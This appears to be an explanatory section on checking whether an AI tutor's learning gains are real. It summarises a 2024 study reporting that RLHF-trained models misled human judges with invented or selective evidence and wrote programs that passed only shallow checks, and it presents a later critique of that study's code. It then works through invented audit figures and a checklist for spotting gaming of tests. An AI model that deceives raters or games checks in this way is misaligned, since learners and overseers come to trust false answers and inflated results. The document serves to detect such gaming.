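When people judge a tutor's explanations, the tutor can earn approval by being convincing as well as by being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates the ratings.

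Researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. Training made the models hardly any more likely to be right, but people approved their answers to reading questions 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on which ratings the researchers had used, and their programs 14.3 points more often.

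The researchers also calculated a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. For the reading questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one set of ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programs they wrote passed the simple checks that people tended to run but failed more thorough ones.

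In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum discussion of the new analysis, suggests that the original author defended the set-up as realistic.

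The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they say it has happened in practice.

The false positive rate is still a useful check. A tester can collect questions the tutor answers wrongly both before and after training, and ask learners to judge both sets of explanations. If they accept 40 of 100 wrong explanations from before training and 60 of 100 from after it, the tutor has become better at persuading people of things that aren't true. An expert has to decide which explanations are wrong, since neither the learners nor the tutor can reliably tell.

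### An invented audit

Suppose a developer has trained a tutor on learners' results in a screening test. On that test, learners go from 40% to 64% right, a normalised gain of 0.40. On a held-out measure with different wording, they go from 40% to 46%, a gain of 0.10. The share that carried over is

0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

or a quarter. It would be too quick to conclude that the other three-quarters came from gaming, because a gap like this can have several innocent causes.

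Some of the gap may be due to chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 400 different people answering one problem each, the share that carried over could plausibly be anything from nothing to about half. If the held-out test came a week later than the first, some of the gap is due to forgetting. Learners may also have tried less hard on a test that didn't count.

The held-out test may also require people to apply what they learned to less familiar kinds of questions, which is harder even for people who haven't been coached. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of questions from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, in which close copies of a question were generally easier than questions with the same mathematics in another style. A good human teacher's pupils might also show a gap between the two tests.

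The best way to separate these causes is to give both tests, on the same schedule, to people who used the tutor before it was trained. The results might look like this:

| Invented gains | Trained measure | Held-out measure | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | A half |
| After training | 0.40 | 0.10 | A quarter |
| Added by training | 0.20 | 0.00 | None |

The unfamiliar wording can explain why only half the gain carried over before training, since nobody had yet trained the tutor on either test. Training then doubled the gain on one test and added nothing to the other. Differences in timing, effort or difficulty that stayed the same throughout can't explain that change, so the extra 0.20 probably came from coaching or something like it. If the gains before training had been 0.10 and 0.025 instead, a quarter would have carried over both before and after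 training. Training would then have quadrupled both gains, and the gap between them would be evidence of a harder test rather than gaming.

A gain that mostly carries over to the held-out test doesn't prove learning either, because both tests may have the same weakness. For example, a marker that prefers polished answers may overrate the tutor's users on both. A held-out measure can also miss bad teaching. Removing the gates from EDUARDO's training doubled handovers but barely changed the held-out measure, simulated gain.

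### How a held-out measure wears out

Besides being misled by luck, a developer who uses a held-out measure to choose between versions may pick one that suits only that measure. Suppose version X of a tutor produces a gain of 0.12 on any reasonable test of screening. Version Y produces only 0.08 on most tests, but 0.15 on the held-out one, because an example it often uses happens to resemble one of the questions. A developer who keeps whichever version does better on the held-out test will keep Y, the worse teacher, and report almost twice its usual gain.

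Choosing versions by their held-out score is enough to make the test less reliable, even though nobody in this example has trained on it or looked at its questions. The choice favours versions that happen to suit the test, and the problem grows with every round. After fifty rounds, the held-out test in effect serves as a second training measure, though a slower one.

Developers can delay gaming of the measure by holding several sets of questions in reserve. It helps if another organisation keeps the questions and releases only the final result. A buyer can also commission a small test of their own, which the developer has had no chance to use when choosing between versions of its system.

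### A checklist for judging a claim

These checks are in order, because a claim that fails an early one may not be worth the effort of the later ones.

1. Find out whether learners took the last test without the AI or its earlier output. If they had either, the result is only aided performance.
2. Ask which measures the developer used to train the tutor and to choose between versions. If the reported test is one of them, ask for results on another.
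3. Look for a comparison group, preferably chosen at random, and see what those people did instead. If they improved almost as much, the pre-test was probably depressed or the second test was easier.
4. Count the people who started and the people in the final result. If many are missing, compare their first scores with everyone else's.
5. Check how long after the lesson the test took place, and whether that is long enough for the purpose of the knowledge.
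6. Compare the gain on the trained measure with the gain on a held-out one, and do the same for the tutor before training. Look at what training added to each.
7. Ask how many times the developer had already used the held-out measure to make a decision.
8. Have an expert check a sample of the tutor's explanations, including some that learners rated highly. Then see whether learners' confidence has risen faster than their scores.
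9. Look at the results for each topic separately. If there is a weighted total, make sure that someone fixed the weights before training, since changing them can raise the total without any more learning.
10. Read some of the conversations for tricks that work only on the test, then give a few learners a problem on which those tricks fail.
11. If the decision is expensive or hard to reverse, wait until someone with no stake in the result has repeated the study with new questions and new learners.
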